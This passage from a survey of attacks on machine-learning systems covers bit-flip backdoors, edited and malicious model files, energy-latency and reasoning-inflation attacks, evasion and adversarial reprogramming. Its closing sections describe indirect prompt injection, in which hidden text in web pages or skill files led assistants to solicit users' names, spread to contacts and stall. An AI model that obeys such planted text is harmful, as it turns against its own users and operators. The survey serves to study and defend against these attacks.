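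These are the best results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. In each attempt, the researchers shifted the model's position in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. Eight attempts were usually enough. The attacker doesn't need to know the weights, since so many of them will do, but does need several other things:

- The attacker's program must run on the same card as the victim's model, as can happen when customers take turns on a shared card. Ordinary user rights are enough.
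- The victim must use software that immediately reuses memory another program has released, so that the attacker can influence where the model goes.
- The card's error correction must be off, which Lin and colleagues say is the default.

The attack also failed on two other cards, and none of the eight bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

An accuracy of 0.1% is easy to notice. The flips change only the copy in memory, so the owner can repair the model by reloading it from disk, though the attacker may repeat the attack.

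### Keeping the rest of the model working

An attacker who wants to steer a model can't change the most destructive bits, because the model must still handle ordinary inputs correctly. The last layer is more suitable because each of its weights affects the score of only one class and no later layers can amplify an error. Attackers have therefore mostly used this layer to plant backdoors, although Rakin and colleagues found it the least useful for ruining a model.

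In *TBT* (2019), the same three researchers planted a backdoor in a quantised ResNet-18 that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They first designed a trigger, a patch covering about 10% of the picture, that strongly activates a few neurons feeding into the last layer. They then adjusted a few of that layer's weights so that the model would give the attacker's label to pictures with the patch and still label other pictures correctly. The attacker has to flip every bit that differs between the old and new weights.

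Li and colleagues' attack, OneFlip, needs only one bit flip and works on full-precision models. The attacker chooses the bit before designing the trigger. Suppose the flip raises a last-layer weight by 0.75, from 0.75 to 1.5. In a picture without the trigger, the neuron connected to this weight might output 0.1, so the flip adds only 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 to the score of the attacker's class, which rarely changes the model's answer. The trigger raises the neuron's output to 10, so the same flip adds 7.5. The neuron then contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15 in total, which is usually enough for the attacker's class to win.

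A much larger weight would allow a weaker trigger, but one bit flip can't raise a positive weight below 1 to a moderately large value such as 10. Flipping the highest exponent bit makes the weight far too large, and flipping any other bit leaves it below 2. Li and colleagues also tested changing a single last-layer weight to a chosen value. Many weights could take values from 1 to 30 with hardly any loss of clean accuracy, but noticeably fewer could take a value of 40.

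The next table compares the two attacks on ResNet-18 with the same ten classes. The models had different starting accuracies and stored their weights differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

| Attack | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT, 8-bit weights | 37 | 91.9% | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| TBT, 8-bit weights | 84 | 91.9% | 82.3% | 91.9% |
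| TBT, 8-bit weights | 413 | 91.9% | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| TBT, 8-bit weights | 803 | 91.9% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| OneFlip, 32-bit weights | 1 | 87.45% | 87.44% | 99.96% |

TBT uses most of its extra flips to protect clean accuracy. It needs 84 flips if the attacker accepts a drop of almost ten percentage points, but 413 to reduce the drop to about three. Over four datasets, including German traffic signs and ImageNet, OneFlip had an average success rate of 99.6% and lowered clean accuracy by an average of 0.06 percentage points. That is about six extra mistakes in 10,000 pictures, so an accuracy test would be no more likely to reveal this backdoor than one planted in the training data.

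Attacks that need more bit flips are much harder to carry out. George Mason University (2025), where the OneFlip team works, calls flipping hundreds of bits impractical. Suppose each flip independently succeeds 90% of the time. An attack that needs 13 flips would then succeed about one time in four, and one that needs 84 about one time in 7,000. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a one-flip backdoor for quantised models as well, so quantisation doesn't rule out such an attack.

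One flipped bit can either stop a model from working or make it work for the attacker, so the two kinds of attack differ mainly in what the attacker must know. GPUHammer works on weights the attacker has never seen. For OneFlip, the attacker must know the model's weights and design, have some clean pictures, and run a program on the same computer. The attacker then has to get the trigger into an input. *Tossing in the Dark*, by Wang, Tang and colleagues, studies how to plant a backdoor by flipping bits with only partial knowledge of the model, but the attack needs more than one flip.

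Disrupting a stored model is easier than steering it, which is the reverse of the order for training data. This is probably because clean examples counteract poison during training, but nothing corrects a weight changed afterwards. An attacker who wants to disrupt the model can change almost any weight in the right place, while one who wants to steer it has to find a weight they can change without anyone noticing.

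### Models edited before download

People who download a model usually can't tell whether its weights are the ones that training produced. Huynh and Hardouin demonstrated this in *PoisonGPT* (2023) with GPT-J-6B, an open language model with six billion parameters. They edited the weights so that the model gave a false answer about the moon landing but otherwise performed as before, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. They then uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the model's real makers.

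This is steering without a trigger. The set of inputs T consists of questions about one subject, and the chosen output t is a false answer. Unlike a false claim planted in web text, the edited fact doesn't have to compete with accurate text on the same subject. Getting people to use the altered copy is harder than making the edit. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Huynh called PoisonGPT mostly an educational example, with little impact because the model wasn't very powerful. The demonstration shows that such an edit is possible, but provides little evidence of how many people a real attacker could mislead.

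An attacker who wanted to stop the model from working could also edit it, and would only have to overwrite the weights with noise. Doing this to a public download would achieve little, because users would notice that the model didn't work and get another copy.

### Malicious code in a model file

Some model files can do damage as soon as they are loaded. Many developers have saved models with pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and these can include instructions to run other code. The security company Synacktiv describes models on Hugging Face in which a manipulated pickle file started a reverse shell when the model was loaded. A reverse shell is a program that connects to the attacker's computer and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's.

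This is ordinary software compromise, much like a malicious email attachment. The attack would work even if the weights in the file were perfect, or if there were none. Neither Err nor Hit, as defined earlier, has to change, because the attacker is targeting the host computer rather than the model's answers. The machine learning pipeline only delivers the attack, since developers are used to downloading large files from strangers and loading them on powerful computers.

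The definition of an attack as an action on an element of the pipeline therefore fits this case only loosely. The attacker tampers with the model file, but does so to control the computer. They could then delete the model, replace its weights, steal its training data or ignore it completely. It seems better to classify what the attacker does next and leave the malicious file itself outside the two purposes.

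### Error correction and its limits

The standard protection against flipped bits is error-correcting memory (ECC). It stores extra bits with each block of data so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. ECC would have stopped the GPUHammer attack on the A6000. It should also stop OneFlip, because the hardware would correct the only bit that attack flips. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%, and they put the loss of memory at 6.5%.

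This protection looked much stronger in 2025 than it does now. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, improved how they accessed the memory and got between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards with error correction off. The best earlier attack on a graphics card had produced 758. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, which holds only four full-precision weights.

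On an A6000 with error correction on, the researchers caused about one double flip an hour. The hardware can detect a double flip but can't correct it, so every program on the card stops and the card needs a reset. If a reset takes about 20 minutes, as in a study of cloud computers that they cite, the card would be unusable for around five and a half hours a day. Error correction keeps the corrupted weights from going unnoticed, but the crashes may be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working.

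A triple flip is worse in another way, because the hardware treats it as a single error, "corrects" a fourth bit and keeps running. The researchers found only one of these on the A6000 with error correction on, so an attacker would have very little choice over which weight to change. Without changing a model, the researchers used multiple flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program may access, and from there took full control of the host computer. As with the malicious file, an attacker could then change any model on that computer, either to stop it working or to make it serve them.

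GPUThor did not flip any bits in the newer cards the researchers tested, or in cards with HBM, the type of memory in NVIDIA's large data-centre cards. The researchers suggest stronger error correction, or memory that counts how often each row is accessed and refreshes the neighbouring rows before their bits flip. The first would take up more memory and bandwidth, and nobody has yet measured the second's overhead on graphics cards. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and triple flips don't show up as failures. Keeping each customer's data in a separate section of memory prevents the GPUHammer attack on another customer's model, but makes sharing less flexible.

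A company could also check the weights in memory against a known good copy. Checking a large model continuously would slow it down, but long gaps between checks would leave time for an attack. The checks would also miss attacks that don't change the weights. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that disabled models by flipping one bit in the code that runs them. The paper reports that the attack evaded all known defences, generally because they protect the model and not this code.

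### Safer formats and signed files

Developers can avoid the pickle problem by using a format, commonly Safetensors, that holds only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. Loading such a file doesn't run any code from it. Developers have to convert older models, preferably on an isolated computer, and some models still come with separate program files that the user must trust. A safe format also doesn't prevent attacks like PoisonGPT, since an edited weight is still a valid number.

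A digital signature addresses that problem more directly. The publisher signs a short code computed from the file, and anyone with the publisher's public key can check that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. This takes little computing time, but publishers have to keep their signing keys secret and users have to make the check. Users could detect an altered copy of GPT-J-6B this way only if they knew that the signature should come from EleutherAI. Someone who trusted "EleuterAI" could find a valid signature from the wrong publisher.

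A signature also doesn't verify how the publisher made the model, so if the model has a backdoor after training, the publisher signs it with the backdoor included. Rowhammer changes the copy in memory, so the file on disk still passes the signature check while the running model gives the attacker's answers.

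## Inputs to a deployed model: slowing it down and making it do another task

An attacker who can't reach the training data or the stored weights can often still send the model an input. This doesn't change the model, so a wrong answer to the attacker's input doesn't affect other users' answers. But the users of an online service share its computers, so a very slow request can delay other requests. A slow input is therefore more useful than a misleading one to an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

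### Why inputs of the same size differ in cost

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced energy-latency attacks, which use inputs called sponge examples to make a model use more energy or take longer to respond. To the researchers' knowledge, these were the first denial-of-service attacks (attacks that make a service unavailable) on the machine learning part of a system. Because longer texts take longer to process, the researchers compared only inputs of the same size, and they still found differences in energy use and processing time.

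One is the number of tokens. A language model usually stores a common word as one token and splits an unfamiliar word into several. In an example from the paper, the 16 letters of "Athazagoraphobia" make four tokens. A single typing mistake raises this to seven, and the 16 characters "A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/" make 16. A translation model then writes its output one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the model. If everything else stays the same, the work grows roughly in proportion to

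(number of input tokens) × (number of output tokens)

An input with four times as many tokens that also produces an output ten times as long would take about 40 times as much computation. The model stops only when it produces an end-of-sentence token, so an attacker looks for inputs that delay this token.

The other reason is the density of activations, the share of neurons whose output isn't zero. Many networks turn every negative output into zero. Some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that activates more neurons makes them use more energy.

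### Searching for costly inputs

Shumailov and colleagues mostly used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts with a pool of random sentences and measures how much computation the model needs to process each one. It keeps the 10% that need the most, joins the left part of one to the right part of another, changes some words at random, and repeats. An attacker can measure the computation by estimating the number of operations if they know the model, or by timing its responses if they don't.

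An attacker who has the weights can also use gradients to adjust an image's pixels, maximising the sum of ‖a_l‖ over all layers l, where a_l is the vector of activations in layer l and ‖a_l‖ is its norm. This makes activations larger throughout the network, so fewer of them are zero.

The table shows how many times more energy and time some language tasks took on a graphics card with attack inputs than with ordinary text of the same size.

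| Task | Input size | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar | 50 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50 | 13.5 | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| English to German (2018 model) | 15 | 1.4 | 30.8 | 26.5 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.8 | 26.4 | 22.9 |

On the pronoun task, random text did about half as much damage as text found by the search, but it did very little on the German translator. Attackers also need some way to measure the model they are attacking. Sponge examples found on one English–German translator multiplied the time or energy it used by 26 to 43, depending on the hardware and on which of the two the researchers measured. The same examples multiplied the time or energy used by three other translators by only 1.6 to 3.3.

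The researchers then tried the attack on Microsoft's Azure translation service, using only response times. Ordinary inputs took an average of 1 millisecond, and the slowest 50-character sponge example took about six seconds. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long. The 6,000-fold difference may overstate the slowdown because the baseline is so short. An ordinary sentence took 56 milliseconds on the researchers' own graphics card, and they suspected that Azure was reusing stored answers, which could have lowered its average. Six seconds is still a long delay for 50 characters. The researchers sent the inputs one at a time, so the test didn't show whether other customers would have had to wait.

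Image classifiers were much harder to slow down. On a simulated chip that skips zeros, the attack raised energy use by only 1–3% compared with ordinary photographs. An image classifier usually resizes every picture to the same dimensions and produces one label, so the attacker can change only the activation density. In ResNet-18, ordinary photographs already produced an overall density of 0.869, and the theoretical maximum was 0.981, so an attack could have raised the density by at most about 13%.

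An attacker may not need to search. According to *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024), simpler attacks using uniform images work about as well and take a fraction of the computation. Researchers have since extended the idea to spiking neural networks, whose neurons exchange brief pulses. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) covers inputs made for one sample and a universal version.

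### Short questions with very long answers

Newer language models have given attackers more to work with. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and a short question can lead to thousands of tokens of reasoning. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ (L_in + L_rp + L_out)

where L_in, L_rp and L_out are the numbers of tokens in the question, the reasoning and the final answer, and κ is the cost per token.

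They trained a language model to write short puzzles that cause long reasoning. Timing the target model is a poor way to guide this training because better puzzles take longer to test. In one series, the time per test rose from 23 to 191 seconds. They instead trained a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the target model's internal state, and each prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds. The table gives the average number of tokens models produced for three kinds of question.

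| Model | Short factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Average of all ten models tested | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The puzzles also read like normal questions. In tests on one model, an input filter flagged only 0.2% of them, but flagged every prompt from Engorgio, an earlier attack that uses strings of gibberish to delay the end of the answer. Engorgio prompts produced fewer than 750 tokens on average across the ten models, perhaps because the method needs access to the weights and these tests allowed only queries. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes a version of the earlier genetic approach for reasoning models that the attacker can only query.

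In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, malicious requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the service handled roughly half as many ordinary requests. If a share p of requests is malicious and each costs r times as much as an ordinary one, their share of the computing time is

p r / (p r + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1, getting 64.3% requires an r of about 16.2, which is also the ratio between the attack puzzles and the short factual questions in the last row of the table. If the other users all asked competition mathematics questions, r would be about 1.6 and the attackers would take only 15% of the time.

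*FragToken* (2026) makes the related objection that attacks of this kind add computing time only to the malicious requests, which matters little when most requests are ordinary. This holds for small attacks under the formula. If r is still 16.2 and one request in a thousand is malicious, the malicious requests would take only 1.6% of the computing time. An attacker would need many accounts to disrupt a large service.

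Who pays for the extra tokens depends on how the provider charges. An attacker with a fixed monthly subscription can run up costs for the provider, but one who pays per token bears the cost. *Chatter Attack* (2026) mentions ways to shift the cost to other customers, such as altering their requests through an untrustworthy intermediary or planting a document for the model to read.

### Object detectors in cars

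Some image models can be slowed down more than classifiers. An object detector in a car proposes many boxes that might contain objects, then compares overlapping boxes to remove duplicates. With n boxes, this can take up to n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, so an attacker tries to make the detector propose boxes for objects that aren't there. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on computing time, describes one that raised the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000. But the total time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, and the detector kept just 18% of its original detections. A less conspicuous version kept 64% and took 24 milliseconds, within the 30-millisecond limit its designers had adopted.

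The survey also summarises an independent test by Monteuuis and colleagues, who ran four such attacks on 15 detectors. The attacks did not transfer between detectors of different versions or sizes, so an attacker would need to know exactly which detector a car uses. Each of three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of objects detected.

### Whom a cut-off would refuse

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before releasing a model, its owner measures how much time or energy ordinary inputs take and sets a limit, and any input that exceeds it gets an error message. Limiting the number of requests is not enough by itself, because a sponge example makes each request take more time or energy. The cut-off limits the damage from each input, but an attacker can still send many inputs that stay just under it.

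A limit on computation per input may also make a service refuse honest requests. If 99% of ordinary inputs need less computation than the limit, a service with a million honest requests a day would refuse 10,000 of them. In a translation service, these would probably include disproportionately many texts with rare technical terms, unusual names or spelling mistakes. People writing in a language that the model splits into many tokens might get error messages especially often.

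The same problem arises with images. Shumailov and colleagues found that some classes of photograph consistently produce denser activations than others, so a limit tight enough to stop an attack that adds 1–3% would also block some ordinary photographs from the denser classes.

The legitimate questions that take a reasoning model the most tokens may be the ones for which people most need the model. DeepSeek-R1 used only 19% more tokens on the average attack puzzle than on the average competition mathematics question, so no token limit would separate the two well. The gaps were larger for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, but a provider would still have to decide how many difficult questions to leave unanswered. The survey by Gu and colleagues also notes that such limits reduce usefulness and fairness.

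The survey distinguishes limits on the input to a slow stage from limits on its output. In an object detector, for example, a limit on the number of boxes saves time only if it applies before the detector compares them, rather than to the number reported afterwards.

An error message doesn't help a car whose driving software needs an answer. Shumailov and colleagues say that such systems must allow for the worst case and have a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the same lane. This would make the passengers safer, but it would also let an attacker stop the car.

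### Evasion as a constrained optimisation problem

An attacker who wants to steer a model through its input usually uses evasion. Instead of looking for the smallest change r that works, as in the earlier formula, the attacker can fix ε, the largest change they can afford, and look for the best r within that limit. If y is the correct label and t a wrong label that the attacker has chosen, there are two versions of the problem:

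for any wrong answer, choose r to maximise L(h(x + r), y)

for a chosen wrong answer, choose r to minimise L(h(x + r), t)

In both, ‖r‖ ≤ ε and x + r must be a valid input. L is now a smooth loss like the one used in training, because with a loss that is always 0 or 1, the attacker can't tell which small changes help.

A linear scanner shows why small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each feature x_i of a file by a weight w_i, adds up the results, and blocks the file if the total is above zero. An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε does best by moving every feature by ε in the direction that lowers the total, which reduces it by ε Σ|w_i|. With 1,000 features, an average |w_i| of 0.02 and ε = 0.05, each change lowers the total by only 0.001 on average, but all of them together lower it by 1. A malicious file with a total of 0.8 would then get through.

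The fast gradient sign method applies this step to a neural network by treating it as roughly linear around x. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and brings r back within the limit whenever it gets too large. Vassilev and colleagues also describe methods for attackers who don't have the weights. These attackers can estimate the right direction from the model's confidence scores, search along the boundary between two labels, or design the attack on their own model and hope that it also works on the target.

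The requirement that x + r be valid is much stricter for software than for photographs, because changing an arbitrary byte may stop a program from running, while changing a pixel slightly still leaves a picture. Vassilev and colleagues report that methods designed for images often produce impossible files or network traffic, although researchers have made working Android malware that evades detection.

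Defences were still weak as of the 2025 guide. In one study it cites, researchers defeated 13 published defences by adapting the attack to each. Adversarial training, which adds attack inputs with correct labels to the training data, is one of the more promising methods according to the guide, but it takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### When any wrong answer will do

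An attacker may need a model to give a particular wrong answer or just any wrong answer. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed glasses frames that can make a face recognition system either fail to recognise the wearer or misidentify them as a particular person. Someone who wants to avoid surveillance may need only the first result, but a burglar who wants the system to open a door needs the second.

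A criminal who only needs a scanner not to recognise a piece of ransomware is somewhere between the two. The scanner described earlier has only two labels, so any error it makes on the ransomware is the one the criminal wants.

Now suppose the scanner has separate labels for ransomware, spyware and worms, and the company blocks all three. Getting the ransomware labelled as spyware would be an error, but it wouldn't help the criminal. They need a label that lets the file through, which could be "clean" or perhaps "unknown". To describe this, the single output t in the earlier definition of Hit can be replaced by a set S of outputs that would satisfy the attacker:

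Hit = the probability that h(x + r) is in S, for an input x drawn from T

If an attacker will accept any error, S contains every label except the correct one. The criminal's S is smaller and depends on what the company does with each label. In both cases, the attack is steering if T contains only the attacker's own files, because the scanner still works for everyone else.

The same method can also be disruptive. Suppose the attacker controls a program that slightly alters all of a company's email attachments, and wants the scanner to make so many mistakes that the staff stop trusting it. The errors then affect everybody's files, and the attacker benefits from the scanner being unreliable rather than from any one label. An untargeted attack can therefore be of either kind, depending on whose inputs the model gets wrong and why the attacker wants the errors.

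### A fixed frame that gives a classifier a new task

In an evasion attack, the attacker tries to make the model get its usual task wrong. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) instead made image classifiers built for ImageNet photographs perform different tasks, including counting the squares in a picture.

The attacker places a 36 × 36-pixel picture of one to ten squares in the middle of a 299 × 299-pixel image and fills the rest with a coloured pattern. This pattern, the adversarial program, is the same for every picture. The attacker also assigns an ImageNet label to each possible number of squares, so the classifier's output "white shark" means three squares and "ostrich" means ten.

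The formula for the pattern is

P = tanh(W ⊙ M)

W contains one adjustable number for each pixel and colour. M is 0 in the middle of the image and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries, so the pattern doesn't cover the small picture. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, the range the classifier accepts. The attacker places the small picture x in the middle of a large image X, with zeros around it, and submits X + P.

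Let g(x) be the correct answer to the new task and c(g(x)) the ImageNet label that stands for it. The attacker then solves:

choose W to minimise the average of −log Pr(c(g(x)) | X + P) + λ‖W‖²

Pr is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. The last term discourages large values in W, which helps the pattern work on new pictures. Unlike ordinary training, which adjusts the classifier's weights, this process adjusts only part of the picture. For the counting task, the frame has 299² − 36² = 88,105 pixels, or 264,315 adjustable numbers across three colours.

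Elsayed and colleagues trained a separate pattern for each combination of task and network. The other tasks were classifying MNIST digits and the small photographs in CIFAR-10, each with ten classes. The table gives the accuracy on new pictures.

| Network | Counting squares | Digits | Small photographs | Digits with shuffled pixels | Digits, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9% | 97.5% | 69.1% | 97.1% | 45.4% |
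| Inception V4 | 99.99% | 96.5% | 66.8% | 97.2% | 18.6% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9% | 97.4% | 67.2% | 96.8% | 11.4% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 62.1% | 96.9% | 10.3% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4% | 96.6% | 63.0% | 96.8% | 17.6% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 58.6% | 97.2% | 93.3% |

Guessing would give about 10% on each task. The shuffled digits look nothing like photographs, so the attack doesn't depend on any resemblance between the old and new tasks. Five of the six untrained networks did much worse, so training on ImageNet seems to help, but Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the random weights may just have been badly scaled. *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) focuses on the role of training and cites later work that reprogrammed networks from one domain to do tasks in another.

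Adversarial training gave almost no protection. An adversarially trained version of Inception V3 still classified 97.5% of the digits correctly after reprogramming. One likely reason is that this defence prepares a network for small changes, while an attacker can make the frame as conspicuous as they like. The researchers also made nearly invisible patterns, and hid the pattern and a shuffled digit inside an ordinary photograph, but accuracy was lower.

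Reprogramming needs a more complicated model than evasion does. In a linear model, each label's score is the sum of one part that depends on the small picture and another that depends on the frame. The frame is the same for every picture, so its part of each label's score never changes. It can make the model favour one label, but it can't change how the model processes the picture. A neural network can be reprogrammed because its layers let the frame affect how it responds to the picture.

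The next table compares the three results that an attacker can get by changing an input.

| Result | What the attacker chooses | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | Only the input to change | h(x + r) ≠ y |
| A chosen wrong answer | The input and a label t | h(x + r) = t |
| A new task | A task g and a code c | h(X + P) = c(g(x)) for new pictures x |

In the last row, the attacker doesn't need to know the right answer for a new picture because the model computes it. This is the clearest case of steering here, since the model does useful work for the attacker. Other users get the same answers as before, but the owner pays for the extra computing.

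Elsayed and colleagues say the most direct use of this attack is to steal computing resources. For example, an attacker might make an online photo service's classifier solve the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and then create spam accounts. Elsayed and colleagues also mention turning AI assistants into spies or spam bots, and using a service for work that its owner forbids on ethical grounds.

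The experiments don't show that stealing computing this way would be worthwhile. The attacker needed the network's weights, labelled examples of the new task, and between 60,000 and 300,000 training steps for each pattern. They could use the same examples to train their own small network instead. The unpoisoned convolutional network in the earlier experiments read 99.13% of MNIST digits correctly. Reprogramming would make more sense if the new task needed a large model that the attacker couldn't afford to run, or if one pattern worked for a very large number of requests.

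## Documents and web pages read by AI assistants

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker leaves instructions in an email, web page or file and waits for an AI assistant to read it. The attacker doesn't have to use the assistant. Vassilev and colleagues point out that the person harmed is often the assistant's user.

### Instructions and outside text in one stream

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. The software joins the developer's standing instructions s, the user's request q and the text of the page z into one sequence of tokens. The model then computes

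Pr(next token | s, q, z)

and repeats this for each token of its answer. Every earlier token can affect the result, and nothing in the calculation restricts z to being material for the summary. The developer can put markers around the page and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. But the markers are also tokens, and the model respects them only as far as it has learned to from examples. A sentence on the page that reads like an instruction may therefore work like one.

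*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, an article from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, describes agent hijacking as the latest form of an old security problem, in which a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from outside data. Conventional software can often keep the two apart by passing outside data only to code that never executes it. This is harder for an assistant because users sometimes want it to follow instructions in a document, such as the installation steps in a software manual. The assistant has to work out which instructions its user would want it to follow.

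### The same channel for both purposes

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the attack and used it for both purposes. They tested it on Bing Chat, a search chatbot that ran on GPT-4, and on mock applications that could search and send email. For Bing Chat, they used web pages on their own computers and hid instructions in comments that a visitor wouldn't see but the chatbot could read through the browser's sidebar.

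In the steering tests, the planted text got Bing Chat to coax users into revealing their real names, offer them a fake gift card, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and leave the *New York Times* out of its answers. In a mock email application, the model forwarded the planted text to everyone in the address book, so the instructions could spread like a computer worm. The instructions often stated only a goal, and the model came up with its own methods of persuasion.

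In other tests, the researchers made the chatbot slow, silent or unable to search properly. They had the same access each time and changed only the wording of the hidden text. With poisoned training data or flipped bits, disabling a system and making it work for the attacker differ greatly in difficulty, but with hidden text an attacker can switch between the two by rewriting a few sentences.

The attacker's purpose is hard to infer from the result. Greshake and colleagues told Bing Chat to summarise search results wrongly, and classed this as an attack on integrity. When they corrupted its search queries instead, it sometimes made up an answer and cited an irrelevant page. They classed that as an attack on availability, because the false answer was only a by-product of the broken search. In both cases, a user would see a false answer with a citation.

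Greshake and colleagues showed what was possible in early 2023, but they measured no success rates and planted nothing in public sources. They found the instructions easy to write, and many worked at the first attempt. An attack on a code-completion tool was less reliable and lost much of its effect in larger programs.

### Stalling, disabling and garbling

Vassilev and colleagues list three techniques for disrupting an assistant this way, all taken from these experiments. In one, the planted text tells the model to do a time-consuming task before it answers. Bing Chat often timed out without answering. The planted text can be short because it can tell the model to repeat a step many times, so limiting input length may not help. The attacker also doesn't need to search for unusual inputs, as they would to find a sponge example, because they can ask for the extra work directly.

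An attacker can also disable a capability. In many assistants the model decides when to use a tool such as a search engine, so an attacker can plant text that forbids searching. This often worked on Bing Chat, though not consistently. The user may not notice, because the model can still answer from memory.

The remaining technique makes the model produce output that breaks a later step. Greshake and colleagues told the chatbot to replace the letters in its search queries with lookalikes from other alphabets. The queries looked normal, but the search engine returned useless results. When they told the chatbot to start every sentence with a special marker that signals the end of a text, it often returned links with no text.

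### Planted problems that use up reasoning

An assistant that times out is obviously not working. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, developed an attack that is harder to notice, in which the user still gets a good answer but the model does far more reasoning to produce it. If R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens that the model writes for question q after reading text z, the attacker's problem is:

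choose z to maximise the average of R(q, z), while keeping the answer about the same

As in the earlier example of the slowed-down scanner, the attacker raises Cost and leaves Err almost unchanged.

The planted text contains a problem for the model to solve. The problems that people find difficult don't necessarily use the most tokens. Three reasoning models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, but 21,080 on a Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues think that models use the most tokens on problems with many small steps they can check, because they keep finding mistakes and going back. The researchers mostly used Markov decision processes, planning problems in which the model has to calculate the long-run value of several states. They then ran an automated search for versions that took even more tokens.

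The attacker must also give the model a reason to solve the problem. Telling it to solve the problem without mentioning the solution didn't work well. Making a minor detail of the answer depend on the solution worked better, so that the problem seemed relevant but hardly affected what the user saw.

The researchers tested nine models on three sets of questions. FreshQA has factual questions, SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, and MuSR has puzzles that need several steps of reasoning, including murder mysteries. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens without and with the planted problem for six of the models.

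| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR murder mysteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13×) | 160 → 7,440 (46×) | 1,300 → 7,710 (6×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13×) | 160 → 6,120 (39×) | 1,180 → 5,680 (5×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6×) | 150 → 2,940 (20×) | 1,030 → 5,770 (6×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6×) | 220 → 4,450 (20×) | 380 → 710 (2×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5×) | 140 → 2,870 (20×) | 670 → 1,810 (3×) |
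| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3×) | 260 → 3,490 (13×) | 800 → 3,980 (5×) |

The planted problem added about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens to o1's reasoning on all three sets. The increase was largest on SQuAD, at 46-fold, because o1 normally needs few reasoning tokens for those questions. The number of added tokens is therefore more useful than the factor for estimating the cost of an attack.

Accuracy usually changed by only a few percentage points. On FreshQA, it rose from 91% to 95% for o1 and fell from 84% to 80% for GPT-5. The largest drop in the table was for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries, from 80% to 66%.

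In a separate test, the attack multiplied o1's reasoning tokens by about 18. Suppose an ordinary question takes 500 reasoning tokens and the price is $20 per million. The reasoning then costs

500 × $20 / 1,000,000 = $0.01

per question, or $1,000 for 100,000 questions. With 18 times as many tokens, each question costs $0.18 and the total is $18,000. This assumes that the assistant reads the planted text for every question. If it did so for only 1% of them, the total would be 99,000 × $0.01 + 1,000 × $0.18 = $1,170, an increase of 17%. The attacker therefore needs a page that many people's questions lead to.

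Here too, the provider bears the cost if users pay a fixed subscription. But the attacker needs no accounts and pays for no computation after planting the text, because honest users' questions trigger the extra reasoning. The attacker also doesn't need access to the target model. Text optimised on o1 multiplied the amount of reasoning DeepSeek-R1 did by 12, slightly more than text optimised on DeepSeek-R1 itself. Text optimised on the smaller o1-mini multiplied o1's reasoning by only 2.9.

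A 2026 revision of the paper adds tests on coding agents, with the problem planted in program code, a project's introductory file, or a "skill" file that tells an agent how to do a type of task. Skill files worked best, multiplying reasoning tokens by 2.8 in Claude Code, 4.3 in Codex and 12.7 in OpenCode, and the finished programs still passed all their tests. Claude Code and Codex also wrote about four times as much output because they created extra files to solve the planted problem.

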